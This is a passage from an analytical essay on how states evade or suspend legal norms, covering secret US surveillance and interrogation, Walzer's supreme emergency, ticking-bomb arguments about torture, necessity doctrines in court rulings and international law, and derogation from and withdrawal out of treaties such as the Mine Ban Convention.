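| NSA surveillance | One OLC lawyer at first, one judge, a few legislators | Almost nothing | December 2005, after four years |
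| CIA interrogation | Lawyers at several agencies, four legislators | Press reports of abuse from 2002 | June 2004 for the first memo, 2006 for the prisons |

The order depends on what counts as the secret. Many people could have guessed that the CIA was holding al Qaeda prisoners somewhere, but hardly anyone could have guessed that the OLC had compared the pain of torture to that of organ failure. Pozen acknowledges this difficulty and has no general solution. His measures can also conflict. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, far more than knew of the NSA programme at first, but most saw only their own part and had nobody independent to tell.

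The American cases also qualify his second measure. Pozen supposes that if a few Justice Department lawyers learned of a secret assassination plot, they would probably object, because their main duty is to enforce the law. But the Justice Department lawyers who knew in 2001 and 2002 approved. The White House had dealt mostly with one lawyer who shared its view of presidential power. Including a new kind of insider makes a secret shallower only if the people keeping it did not choose that insider for his opinions.

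Deeper secrets do not always do more harm. The CIA's programme was the shallowest secret and probably did the most direct harm to the people in its custody. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars pay too little attention to shallow secrets that hide illegal conduct. The CIA's prisons became a secret of this kind after 2005, when the public knew roughly what the government was hiding but the courts still would not hear the victims' cases.

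### The case for secrecy

Some operations need secrecy, because a terrorist who knows which calls the NSA can intercept will stop making them. Hayden said in 2006 that the NSA would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers if the programme had existed earlier. But this argument justifies hiding targets and methods much more than legal reasoning. In early 2006 the Justice Department published much of its 2004 legal analysis of the surveillance, and the programme continued for another year. The secrecy also made the surveillance less useful. CIA officials told the inspectors general that too few working analysts had access, and FBI agents complained that the leads they received lacked detail. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

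Pozen accepts that governments need shallow secrets. His remedy, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) summarizes it, is for the government to disclose in general terms what it is doing without giving the specifics. For the NSA, this could have meant telling Congress and the public that the president wanted to wiretap without warrants, and asking for a change in the law. This remedy would have helped less with interrogation, because the government published a general standard in December 2004 and readers reasonably assumed that it had ruled out the worst methods. A general disclosure can mislead people if officials keep secret how they apply it.

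Another objection is that a government acknowledges a norm when it hides a breach of it. The American case supports this, since officials kept the facts from Powell, Mora and most of Congress, none of whom would have helped an enemy. The officials' shame was real, and it gave the later exposures their force. But it affected what they said far more than what they did, and it gave them a reason to tell few people, which excluded those most likely to stop them.

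Inspections also depend on secrecy, because governments and companies will not open a laboratory to foreigners who might publish its designs. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared that visits would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The fear is legitimate, but an inspection system can be designed around it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors must keep what they see confidential, and a plant may cover sensitive equipment if it shows in another way that it is complying. If doubts about compliance remain, the inspectorate must report them to a council of 41 governments.

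## Emergency arguments: supreme emergency and the ticking bomb

Secrecy spares officials from having to defend a breach, but some governments and philosophers have defended breaches openly. They admit that an act is forbidden but claim that the stakes outweigh the prohibition. The August 2002 memo included a claim of this kind, a necessity defence, as a fallback in case its definition of torture failed. Two versions of the argument have shaped the debate. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that leaders may have to kill civilians when their people face destruction. Many other writers have argued that an interrogator may torture a prisoner who knows where a bomb is. Both arguments concern very rare cases, but in practice officials under pressure decide whether their own case qualifies.

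### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and gave it a strict meaning. The rules of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Walzer thinks leaders may override that prohibition only under these conditions:

- The danger is imminent.
- The danger is of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Losing territory or paying an indemnity is not enough.
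- No other way of fighting offers a reasonable chance of avoiding it.

Even in a supreme emergency, the victims keep their rights. The killing is still murder, and the leaders who order it are guilty, although they are doing what their office requires.

Walzer rejects the looser idea that a country may do anything once its back is to the wall. The British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that a man about to be killed will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people can accept risks rather than attack the innocent, and that we often say they must. Governments also say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, even if defeat would do them little harm.

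His example is the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 Bomber Command's orders forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews had orders to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they were to aim at residential areas rather than dockyards or factories. British bombers could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Bomber Command could hit little smaller than a city, and Britain had no other means of attacking Germany.

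Walzer describes the choice as wagering a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. He thinks the wager was defensible from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, provided leaders had looked hard for alternatives. After that, the third condition no longer held. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities, but he wanted the bombing to continue on an increasing scale. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Most died after the period Walzer counts as an emergency, and he calls those later raids indefensible.

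Walzer also denies that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima met the test of supreme emergency. American leaders said the bomb averted an invasion of Japan that would have killed far more people. Walzer answers that the United States was itself responsible for that threat, because it insisted on unconditional surrender when it could have tried to negotiate. On his account, a government cannot claim an emergency that its own war aims created.

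### Objections to Walzer

Walzer accepts that a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, so he has to explain why a nation may. He rejects the answer that killing some people saves more, because it would give large nations rights that small ones lack. Instead, he says that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable, and that the survival of political communities is among the highest values of international society. He admits that he is not sure he can account for the difference between a person and a nation. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the value of a community explains why its destruction would be terrible, but not why a child in another country should die to prevent it.

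Critics have also pointed out that Walzer elsewhere condemns terrorism without exception, though the early British raids seem to fit his description of it. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation in which a war can be justified ought to be one, which would make the exception as common as justified war. Walzer could reply that Japan's aggression justified war without creating such an emergency, but that reply is difficult for someone who values the freedom of political communities so highly, since most invasions threaten it.

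In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron considers whether an enemy could use the same argument. In early 1945 German leaders told their people that defeat meant annihilation. Walzer would dismiss the claim because most of them were defending a monstrous regime, but soldiers who believed it would have thought they met all his conditions. If only the just side may use the exception, someone has to decide which side is just, and each side will decide in its own favour.

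The British case raises doubts even on Walzer's terms. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain in September 1940, before British bombers were ordered to aim at city centres, though the British could not be sure he would not try again. Most bombs fell miles from their targets, so it is hard to say how much the early raids lowered the chance of a German victory. But Walzer's conditions concern what leaders reasonably believed, so neither point settles the matter.

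The more serious problem is that the bombing went on for nearly three years after the emergency ended. By then Britain had built the bombers, trained the crews and found a new argument, that the raids would shorten the war. Walzer hoped that guilt would limit the exception. He notes that after the war the British government gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and he sees this as a small step back towards the rules. But Churchill, who was ultimately responsible, never admitted a wrong, and Harris's admirers put up a statue of him in London in 1992. Guilt that arrives after a war cannot restrain anyone during it, and Walzer excludes legal punishment.

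### The ticking bomb

Jamie Mayerfeld, who opposes torture, states the usual argument for it. The police have caught a man who planted a bomb that will kill innocent people, but he won't say where it is. If torture is the only way to find the bomb in time, surely the police may torture him, and so torture is sometimes justified.

The emergency argument for torture is old. Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011) credits the philosopher Jeremy Bentham with the supreme version, in which torturing one criminal would save a hundred innocent people from torture. Bentham required only enough suspicion to justify an arrest. Later writers imagined larger threats. Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* traces the example of an atom bomb ticking in a city to the lawyer Charles Black, who used it well before September 2001, and that of a suitcase of smallpox to the judge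 Richard Posner.

The Prindle Institute (2022) reports that British politicians, including the former prime ministers Theresa May and Boris Johnson, also used the ticking bomb example in evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

The ticking-bomb exception is easier to accept than Walzer's in one way, because the man who planted the bomb is not innocent. But it is also much wider. A supreme emergency threatens a whole people and might happen to a country once in a century, whereas a police force could believe several times a year that a prisoner knows about an attack.

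The American philosopher Henry Shue helped begin the modern debate with his 1978 article *Torture*. Defenders of torture often say that if killing in war can be right, torture must sometimes be right too, because it leaves its victim alive. Shue answered that a soldier in combat can fight back, whereas a prisoner under torture is defenceless. The prisoner also cannot reliably end the pain by complying, because he may not have the information, and the torturer may not believe him. Shue conceded that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking bomb, but he wanted it to stay illegal so that anyone who tortured would have to justify it to a court afterwards.

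In *Torture in Dreamland*, Shue (2006) withdrew that concession as a guide for officials, arguing that the example is misleading in two ways. It assumes things officials rarely have, such as the right man and a prompt, true answer. It also leaves out the organization and trained staff that torture needs to work at all, and those staff will not wait idly for the one perfect case. Shue could still accept that torture would be permissible in the imagined case.

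### Working out the odds

The American legal philosopher David Luban makes a similar complaint in detail in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). He objects that the example stipulates facts that interrogators have to guess. An invented case shows the difference this makes. The police are holding a suspect and fear a bomb that would kill 100 people. Each estimate below assumes that the ones above it are true.

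| What has to be true | In the thought experiment | In the officers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bomb | 100% | 80% |
| The prisoner knows where it is | 100% | 50% |
| He tells the truth under torture | 100% | 50% |
| The answer comes in time | 100% | 50% |
| All four together | 100% | 10% |

A 10% chance of saving 100 people saves ten lives on average, and someone who counts only lives may still think that justifies one man's agony. So the multiplication does not refute the argument, but the argument is now about torturing a suspect rather than a guilty man. There is a 40% chance that this prisoner knows where a bomb is, so the officers should expect six out of ten such prisoners to have nothing to tell them.

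Luban uses a similar calculation to ask where the reasoning would stop. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people also saves ten lives on average, so may officials torture nine people for it? If one prisoner in a group of fifty knows something, may they torture all fifty? If a suspect will not talk, may they torture his child? People who find the ticking bomb argument persuasive usually refuse at some point, which suggests that the number of lives saved was not their only reason.

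A single case also doesn't show how officials choose whom to torture. Suppose the police have a standing policy of torturing anyone who seems to fit the example. Over some years they hold 1,010 suspects, ten of whom know of a live bomb. The officers correctly identify eight of the ten, but they also wrongly pick out 50 of the other 1,000. Of the 58 people they torture, only about 14% know of a bomb, compared with the 40% that the officers estimated.

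Four of the eight who know tell the truth, two of them in time, so the policy stops two bombs and saves 200 people. If ordinary questioning or searches would have found one of those bombs anyway, the gain is 100 lives. The police also torture fifty people who know nothing, and must check whatever those people make up to stop the pain. If the policy angers enough people to cause one extra bombing of the same size, the gain disappears.

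All these numbers are invented, and a defender of torture could choose more favourable ones. The error rate would still matter a great deal. Prisoners with vital knowledge are rare, so even careful officials will select many who have none. Real agencies have not been especially careful. The Senate committee found that the CIA held people who did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. Luban writes that Israeli interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives before a court stopped them in 1999.

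Luban also examines the case that defenders cite most often. In 1995 Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks, nearly killing him, and learned of an al Qaeda plot against eleven American airliners. They had not known of any such plot when they began, so it cannot have been their reason for torturing him. The benefit of the torture is also disputed, because the police had seized a computer containing details of the plan.

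### Justification, excuse and permission

Much of the argument about the ticking bomb confuses three claims. A justification means torture was right in the circumstances. An excuse means it was wrong but the torturer deserves less blame, perhaps none. An institutional permission is a rule, made in advance, that allows a class of officials to torture. A philosopher who accepts the justification need not accept the permission. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but thinks the case against it cannot plausibly be absolute. Walzer's view does not fit neatly into these categories, because he thinks a leader may be right to act and still be guilty.

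Crooked Timber's *The ticking bomb problem* (2004) treats an emergency as only a partial excuse for torture. It argues that the state should prosecute every case. An interrogator who faced a proven, immediate danger and confessed at once might plead for a lighter sentence, but should still lose his job and spend some time in prison. It also argues that such cases would be so rare that the problem has no practical relevance.

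Soon after September 2001, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue "torture warrants", much as they issue search warrants. In *Warming Up to Torture* (2006), he says that he personally opposes torture but thinks democracies have used it and will keep using it in extreme situations. If so, the choice is between hidden torture by junior officials and torture for which somebody is accountable. *The Torturer's Apprentice*, in The Nation, summarizes his further argument that an officer who relied on a necessity defence would still risk prosecution, and that courts should carry that burden instead.

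Events in 2002 give some support to his premise that officials will torture anyway. But the FBI and many military lawyers refused to take part, so the outcome looks less inevitable. Warrants also seem unlikely to replace hidden torture. An officer without enough evidence to persuade a judge might still act in secret, and the country would then have both authorized and secret torture.

A judge who hears only from the government, in secret and under time pressure, is also a weak check. The American surveillance court works this way and has approved nearly every application, though this may be partly because officials prepare them carefully. The OLC's opinions served much the same purpose as warrants and did little to restrain the CIA. Elaine Scarry, in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, points out that each warrant would lift the prohibition for that case, leaving it in force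 only where nobody had asked for an exception.

Luban replies that torture is always a practice. Someone has to teach the techniques, and doctors have to keep prisoners alive. The official who weighs the lives at stake seldom inflicts the pain, and the person who does knows only that the usual rules no longer apply. In Argentina, militants fled if a comrade had been missing for 48 hours, so the armed forces had two days to get useful information from a prisoner. The torture began with something close to a ticking-bomb rationale. According to Luban, many torturers had qualms at first, but by the end of the campaign young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture.

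In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), whose abstract the blog Jus Cogens reproduces, Waldron also argues that the ban is a legal archetype, a single rule that stands for the law's wider commitment to avoid brutality. Legal systems routinely use force through arrest, questioning and prison, and people can accept this partly because they trust that the state will not break them with pain. Judges also use the ban to decide other cases. In *Rochin v. California* (1952), police had a suspect's stomach pumped for drugs, and the Supreme Court threw out the evidence because the method was too close to "the rack and the screw". If torture became lawful, judges would have less reason to reject a method for resembling it.

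Waldron's prediction is hard to test, but a standard from *Rochin* has been used to argue for permitting torture. American courts took from that case the standard of whether conduct "shocks the conscience", which judges had built by treating torture as the extreme case. Dershowitz suggested that a torture warrant could satisfy it, and the OLC used it in 2005 to approve waterboarding.

### Three court rulings

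In 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court tried to leave interrogators a possible excuse for using force without giving them permission to use it. It ruled against the security service's physical interrogation methods because no statute authorized them. The government had relied on the necessity defence in the criminal code, but the Court held that this defence protects a person who improvises in an emergency and that a government cannot base standing instructions on it. An interrogator who used force in a real ticking-bomb case could still plead necessity at trial.

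The Court left two openings. It said that a danger could count as imminent even if the bomb would not go off for days or perhaps weeks, so long as the explosion was certain and nothing else could prevent it. It also said that the attorney general could set out the circumstances in which he would not prosecute, and he did so within weeks. Such guidelines remove in advance much of the uncertainty an interrogator would face if he had to rely on a court to excuse him at trial.

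Israel's Public Committee Against Torture counted more than a thousand complaints by detainees about the security service by 2018, and prosecutors had charged no interrogator. Fares Tbeish, a Hamas member, said that interrogators had beaten him and forced him into painful positions. In November 2018 three justices refused to order a criminal investigation. They accepted that the necessity defence covered the interrogators and that their methods did not amount to torture. In their reading, the need to act had to be imminent, but the attack itself could be further off. They also accepted internal rules under which interrogators consult their superiors before using "special means".

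The justices presented the *Tbeish* decision as an application of the 1999 ruling. Critics, including the Israeli lawyer Smadar Ben-Natan, argue that it authorizes what that ruling prohibited. The critics have the better case, because an interrogator who follows a procedure for getting advice before using force is not improvising.

A 2002 case in Germany came very close to the ticking-bomb thought experiment. That September, Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and collected a ransom. After his arrest, he misled the police about where the boy was. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, believed the boy might still be alive and ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. Within about ten minutes, Gäfgen told the police where to look. They had the right man, and he knew where the boy was and told the truth, but he had already killed the boy.

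A German court rejected Daschner and the officer's claim of necessity and convicted them, but gave them only warnings and small suspended fines. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not torture, and that the ban on both allows no exception, even to save a child's life. The Court accepted that the officers' motives could reduce their penalty, but it found the fines almost token and criticized Daschner's later promotion.

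### Necessity between states

International law has its own necessity defence, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity only if breaking its duty was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. As an example, the Commission cites Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign oil tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the ship to limit the oil spill, and no government protested.

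These conditions resemble Walzer's, but the limits are stricter. The state must not seriously damage an essential interest of the countries to which it owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole. It cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the situation, which recalls Walzer's answer about Hiroshima. A treaty can also exclude the plea, as the Convention against Torture does in article 2(2). No state can use necessity to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the bans on torture and genocide.

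Pleading necessity does not end the duty, either. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) heard Hungary's claim that environmental danger had forced it to abandon a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The Court accepted that necessity can be a defence but found the danger neither certain nor imminent enough. It added that even a valid plea would not have terminated the treaty, because the duty to comply resumes once the necessity has passed. The defence is narrower than a declared suspension under a treaty's own emergency clause, and much narrower than withdrawal.

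The ICJ came closest to Walzer's position in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. By seven votes to seven, on its president's casting vote, the court said that using or threatening to use them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether it would be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

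The Court said only that it could not reach a conclusion, which is weaker than permission. Leaving the question open is still odd, because the rules on civilians and unnecessary suffering apply equally to both sides in a war, whichever is defending itself, and a state does not escape them by showing that it is losing. Nuclear-armed governments can now cite the opinion to support their deterrence policies, and each would judge for itself whether its survival was at stake.

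### An exception in theory

A norm can survive even if its defenders admit they can imagine a case in which they would break it. Almost everyone who accepts the rule against murder could invent such a case. Shue and McMahan make this admission about torture, and neither has made torture easier to authorize. Opinio Juris quotes Waldron, who defends an absolute ban, on how hard it is to make sense of keeping the commandment when so much of value weighs against doing so.

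The risk arises when officials know beforehand that the exception will cover them. In Germany, two officers who broke the rule were convicted. The convictions were lenient, but they gave the next police chief no assurance that he would escape one. In Israel, the exception formally remained an excuse, but prosecution guidelines and consultation procedures gradually made it work like a permission. In the United States, the OLC gave its assurance before the interrogations began, and no officer who relied on it had to plead necessity.

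The greater danger in Israel may explain the difference better than the legal rules do. Germany was dealing with one kidnapping, whereas Israel had suffered years of suicide bombings. German courts might well become more lenient too after a long bombing campaign. Still, the Israeli exception widened through identifiable legal steps, and judges could have refused most of them.

Refusing a legal exception also has a drawback, because an official who expects prison for torture has a reason to hide it. This is Dershowitz's best point, but it is a stronger argument for prosecutors who are independent of the security services and can see the interrogation records than for torture warrants. Conflicts between states seldom lead to a trial, so a government that claims a supreme emergency judges its own case. The British bombing after 1942 suggests that such a government may keep using the exception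 after the emergency ends.

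## Legal ways out: derogation, suspension and withdrawal

A government that pleads necessity claims an exception that its treaty may not contain. But many treaties have legal ways out that a government can use without admitting a violation. Derogation temporarily suspends particular duties in a declared emergency. The general law of treaties also lets a party suspend a whole treaty on a few grounds, such as a serious breach by another party. Withdrawal ends the duties altogether, usually after a notice period. Courts and expert committees review derogations, and the other parties can dispute a suspension, but hardly anyone can overrule a withdrawal.

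### Derogation

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to derogate from some of its obligations in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the bans on torture and slavery still apply. It must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the measures end. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, can examine the derogation when it reviews the state's reports or hears individual complaints, but it cannot enforce its views.

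Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets almost the same test, but under it the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments. The Court usually defers to governments on whether an emergency exists and examines more closely whether the measures were necessary.

After the September 11 attacks, Britain wanted to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might be tortured at home. In late 2001 it used article 15 to derogate from the right to liberty and held them without trial. In December 2004 Britain's highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. Parliament replaced the law within months, and in 2009 the European Court agreed with the British judges. Some of the men had spent more than three years in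 prison. But the government had publicly stated what it was doing and on what legal basis, which gave the courts a definite measure to judge.

Stricter review of a derogation can lead a government to leave a treaty. The Greek officers who seized power in 1967 also derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Commission of Human Rights found that no emergency had threatened the life of the nation. In December 1969, as other governments prepared to suspend Greece from the Council of Europe, the regime left the organization and renounced the Convention.

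### Who derogates and why

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, counted 586 derogations by 33 states from the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru filed 264, so they also counted the years each state had a derogation in effect. Britain had the most, with 28.

"Emergency and Escape" (2011), a study of derogations from 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies and countries whose courts can check the executive are the most likely to derogate. It attributes this to domestic politics, because voters, judges and campaigners in these countries can punish a government for restricting rights. By formally derogating, the government can assure them that the restriction is necessary, temporary and lawful, which gives it more time. Autocracies have less need to derogate because few people can hold them to account for breaking the treaty.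 When they do derogate, they tend to give little information and to continue for years. Stable democracies also derogate for long periods, but only if they face extreme political violence.

The British case fits this account well, since a domestic court ended the detentions. It is less certain that the pattern is general. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during COVID-19, found that those derogations did not follow the pattern. That may be because a pandemic hits every kind of government at once, and the earlier finding could still hold for wars and terrorism.

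The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but is not among the 33 states. Derogating could not have legalized the CIA's interrogations, though it might have covered detention without trial. The government instead maintained that the Covenant did not apply outside American territory. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that without an escape clause, governments in a crisis would more often violate rights secretly. The American example suggests a limit to this argument, since officials who think they can avoid review altogether have little reason to invite it by derogating.

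### Suspension under the Vienna Convention

Some human rights treaties have derogation clauses for emergencies, but most arms control treaties do not. A party that wants to suspend an arms control treaty has to rely on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention allows suspension if all the parties consent. Otherwise, the main grounds are material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances.

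A material breach is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more parties, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty. A breach never justifies suspending the protections that humanitarian treaties give people.

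A fundamental change of circumstances is much harder to establish. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor, writes in *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Vienna Convention took effect. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's reliance on this ground in the Danube dams case.

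A party that invokes either ground must notify the others and normally wait three months for objections. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, but often no court has jurisdiction over the dispute. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which had no suspension clause. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but Russia still refused inspections.

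### Withdrawal to protect supreme interests

Nuclear arms control treaties usually allow a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The wording hardly changed between 1963 and 1996, although the notice requirements did.

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Must it describe the events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three months | All other parties | No |
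| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, not in force | Six months | All other parties, the treaty's executive council, its depositary and the Security Council | Yes |

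Under each of these treaties, the withdrawing state itself decides whether events are grave enough to justify leaving. During the notice period, the other parties can still try to persuade it to stay. Where the Security Council also receives notice, it can treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace. The United States used the withdrawal clause of the ABM Treaty in 2001 and that of the INF Treaty in 2019.

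The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, saying that other states were acquiring weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. The treaty ended six months later, and within days the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia then declared itself free of START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. The immediate damage therefore looked small, though in 2018 Putin cited the American withdrawal to justify a new generation of nuclear weapons.

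North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It is doubtful that a state can resume an old notice period this way, and the other parties have never agreed on North Korea's status. The Security Council did not demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea had probably violated the treaty before leaving, and the withdrawal clause gave it a legal argument for continuing the same activities.

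### What a way out should cost

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied a similar design problem. Almost all trade agreements let a government restrict imports temporarily when pressure at home becomes unusually strong. In their model, governments agree in advance on the cost of using this escape clause, and the best cost is neither too low nor too high.

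Two countries promise each other low tariffs. Each gains 10 points a year when the other keeps the promise. A country loses 4 points by keeping its own promise in an ordinary year and 16 in a hard year, when whole industries are failing. One year in five is hard. A country may openly suspend its promise for a year by paying the other a fee. It may also cheat, but there is a one-in-three chance that the other will find out and end the treaty. The cheater would then lose 45 points, so its average loss from cheating is 15 points.

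| Fee | In an ordinary year, each country | In a hard year, each country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Pays the fee and raises tariffs | Pays the fee and raises tariffs |
| 10 points | Keeps its promise | Pays the fee and raises tariffs |
| 20 points | Keeps its promise | Cheats |

With a fee of 3 points, a country always loses fewer points by escaping than by complying, so the treaty has no effect. With a fee of 10, each country receives 10 points every year, either from trade or as compensation. It gives up 4 points in four years out of five and 10 points in the fifth, an average of 5.2, so it gains an average of 4.8 points a year. With a fee of 20, a country loses the fewest points in a hard year by cheating.

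Perfect detection would stop the cheating, but it could also keep some countries from signing. Suppose a third country expects three hard years in five. If it could not cheat and the fee was too high for it, it would lose an average of 11.2 points a year by keeping its promise and gain only 10, so it would refuse to sign.

Security treaties fit this model only loosely. A state that leaves one seldom compensates anyone. Instead, it must wait out a notice period, face other governments' disapproval and risk their arming in response. A government that believes its survival is at stake may accept all of these, so they matter most when the case for leaving is doubtful. A six-month wait that does little harm in peacetime may be intolerable during an invasion.

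### The mine ban

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice. The party must fully explain its reasons but does not have to claim that extraordinary events have occurred. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, the withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, has a similar rule.

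In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. That month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention too, because the military threat from Russia had grown. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* (2025) quotes the speaker of Lithuania's parliament as saying that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to use mines at the moment, so it apparently mainly wanted the option. All four countries promised to keep observing humanitarian law.

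The three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the *Final report* (2025) on that December's meeting of the parties. These were the first withdrawals in the Convention's history. War would have delayed them, but none of the five states was at war, so they took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The other parties noted the withdrawals "with regret" but accepted that the five had used a right under article 20.

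The International Campaign to Ban Landmines objected that withdrawal would endanger the countries' own people and align them with governments trying to weaken international norms. Mines keep killing after a war ends, and most of their victims are civilians. The five governments could reply that Russia had mined Ukraine extensively, and that a defender who gives up mines may lose more territory, with worse results for civilians. Which argument is stronger depends partly on how well mines would work on those borders, which nobody can know before a war there.

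Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave in time. Its parliament voted to suspend the Convention until Russian aggression completely stops, and its notice to the United Nations gave 17 July 2025 as the starting date. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that Ukraine needed at least "parity" with Russia, which had never joined the Convention and was using mines extensively. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) gives the ministry's legal argument that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine joined and that the ban now restricted its right of self-defence.

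Russia's conduct cannot count as a material breach, because Russia is not a party. The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* rejects this ground because the ban applies in war as well as in peace. Kolb is a little more sympathetic. He notes that the legal test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have foreseen it. Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would not have to fight a country that used mines. But he concludes that the argument is very uncertain and that Ukraine could not suspend the Convention with immediate effect.

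Ukraine's argument also seems weak because the drafters knew that some powerful states were staying out, and they wrote article 20 to keep parties bound during wars. A general doctrine that released any party attacked by a state outside the Convention would defeat that rule when it was supposed to apply.

Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Convention. At the December 2025 meeting, the parties affirmed that the Convention does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. They imposed no penalty, and most sympathized with Ukraine's position.

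In April 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman defended the decision again, according to LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобов'язань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026). He said the decision was about protecting people "here and now", not about reciprocity. This is closer to an emergency argument than to one based on the law of treaties. He also cited the decisions of Poland, Finland and the Baltic states as evidence that Ukraine was not alone.

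Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the Convention had 162 parties by late November 2026. It says Ukraine has violated the Convention by acquiring, producing and using newly made mines, some of them delivered by drone. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Casualties from mines and other explosive remnants reached at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, but this is little evidence about the effect of the withdrawals because half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

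### Whether leaving spreads

The five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Convention respected its rules more than Ukraine did. They stayed bound until their notice periods ended, did not redefine mines or hide them, and let their neighbours know when the ban would stop applying. Ukraine was also open, which let other governments object, but it claimed a right that the Convention does not give.

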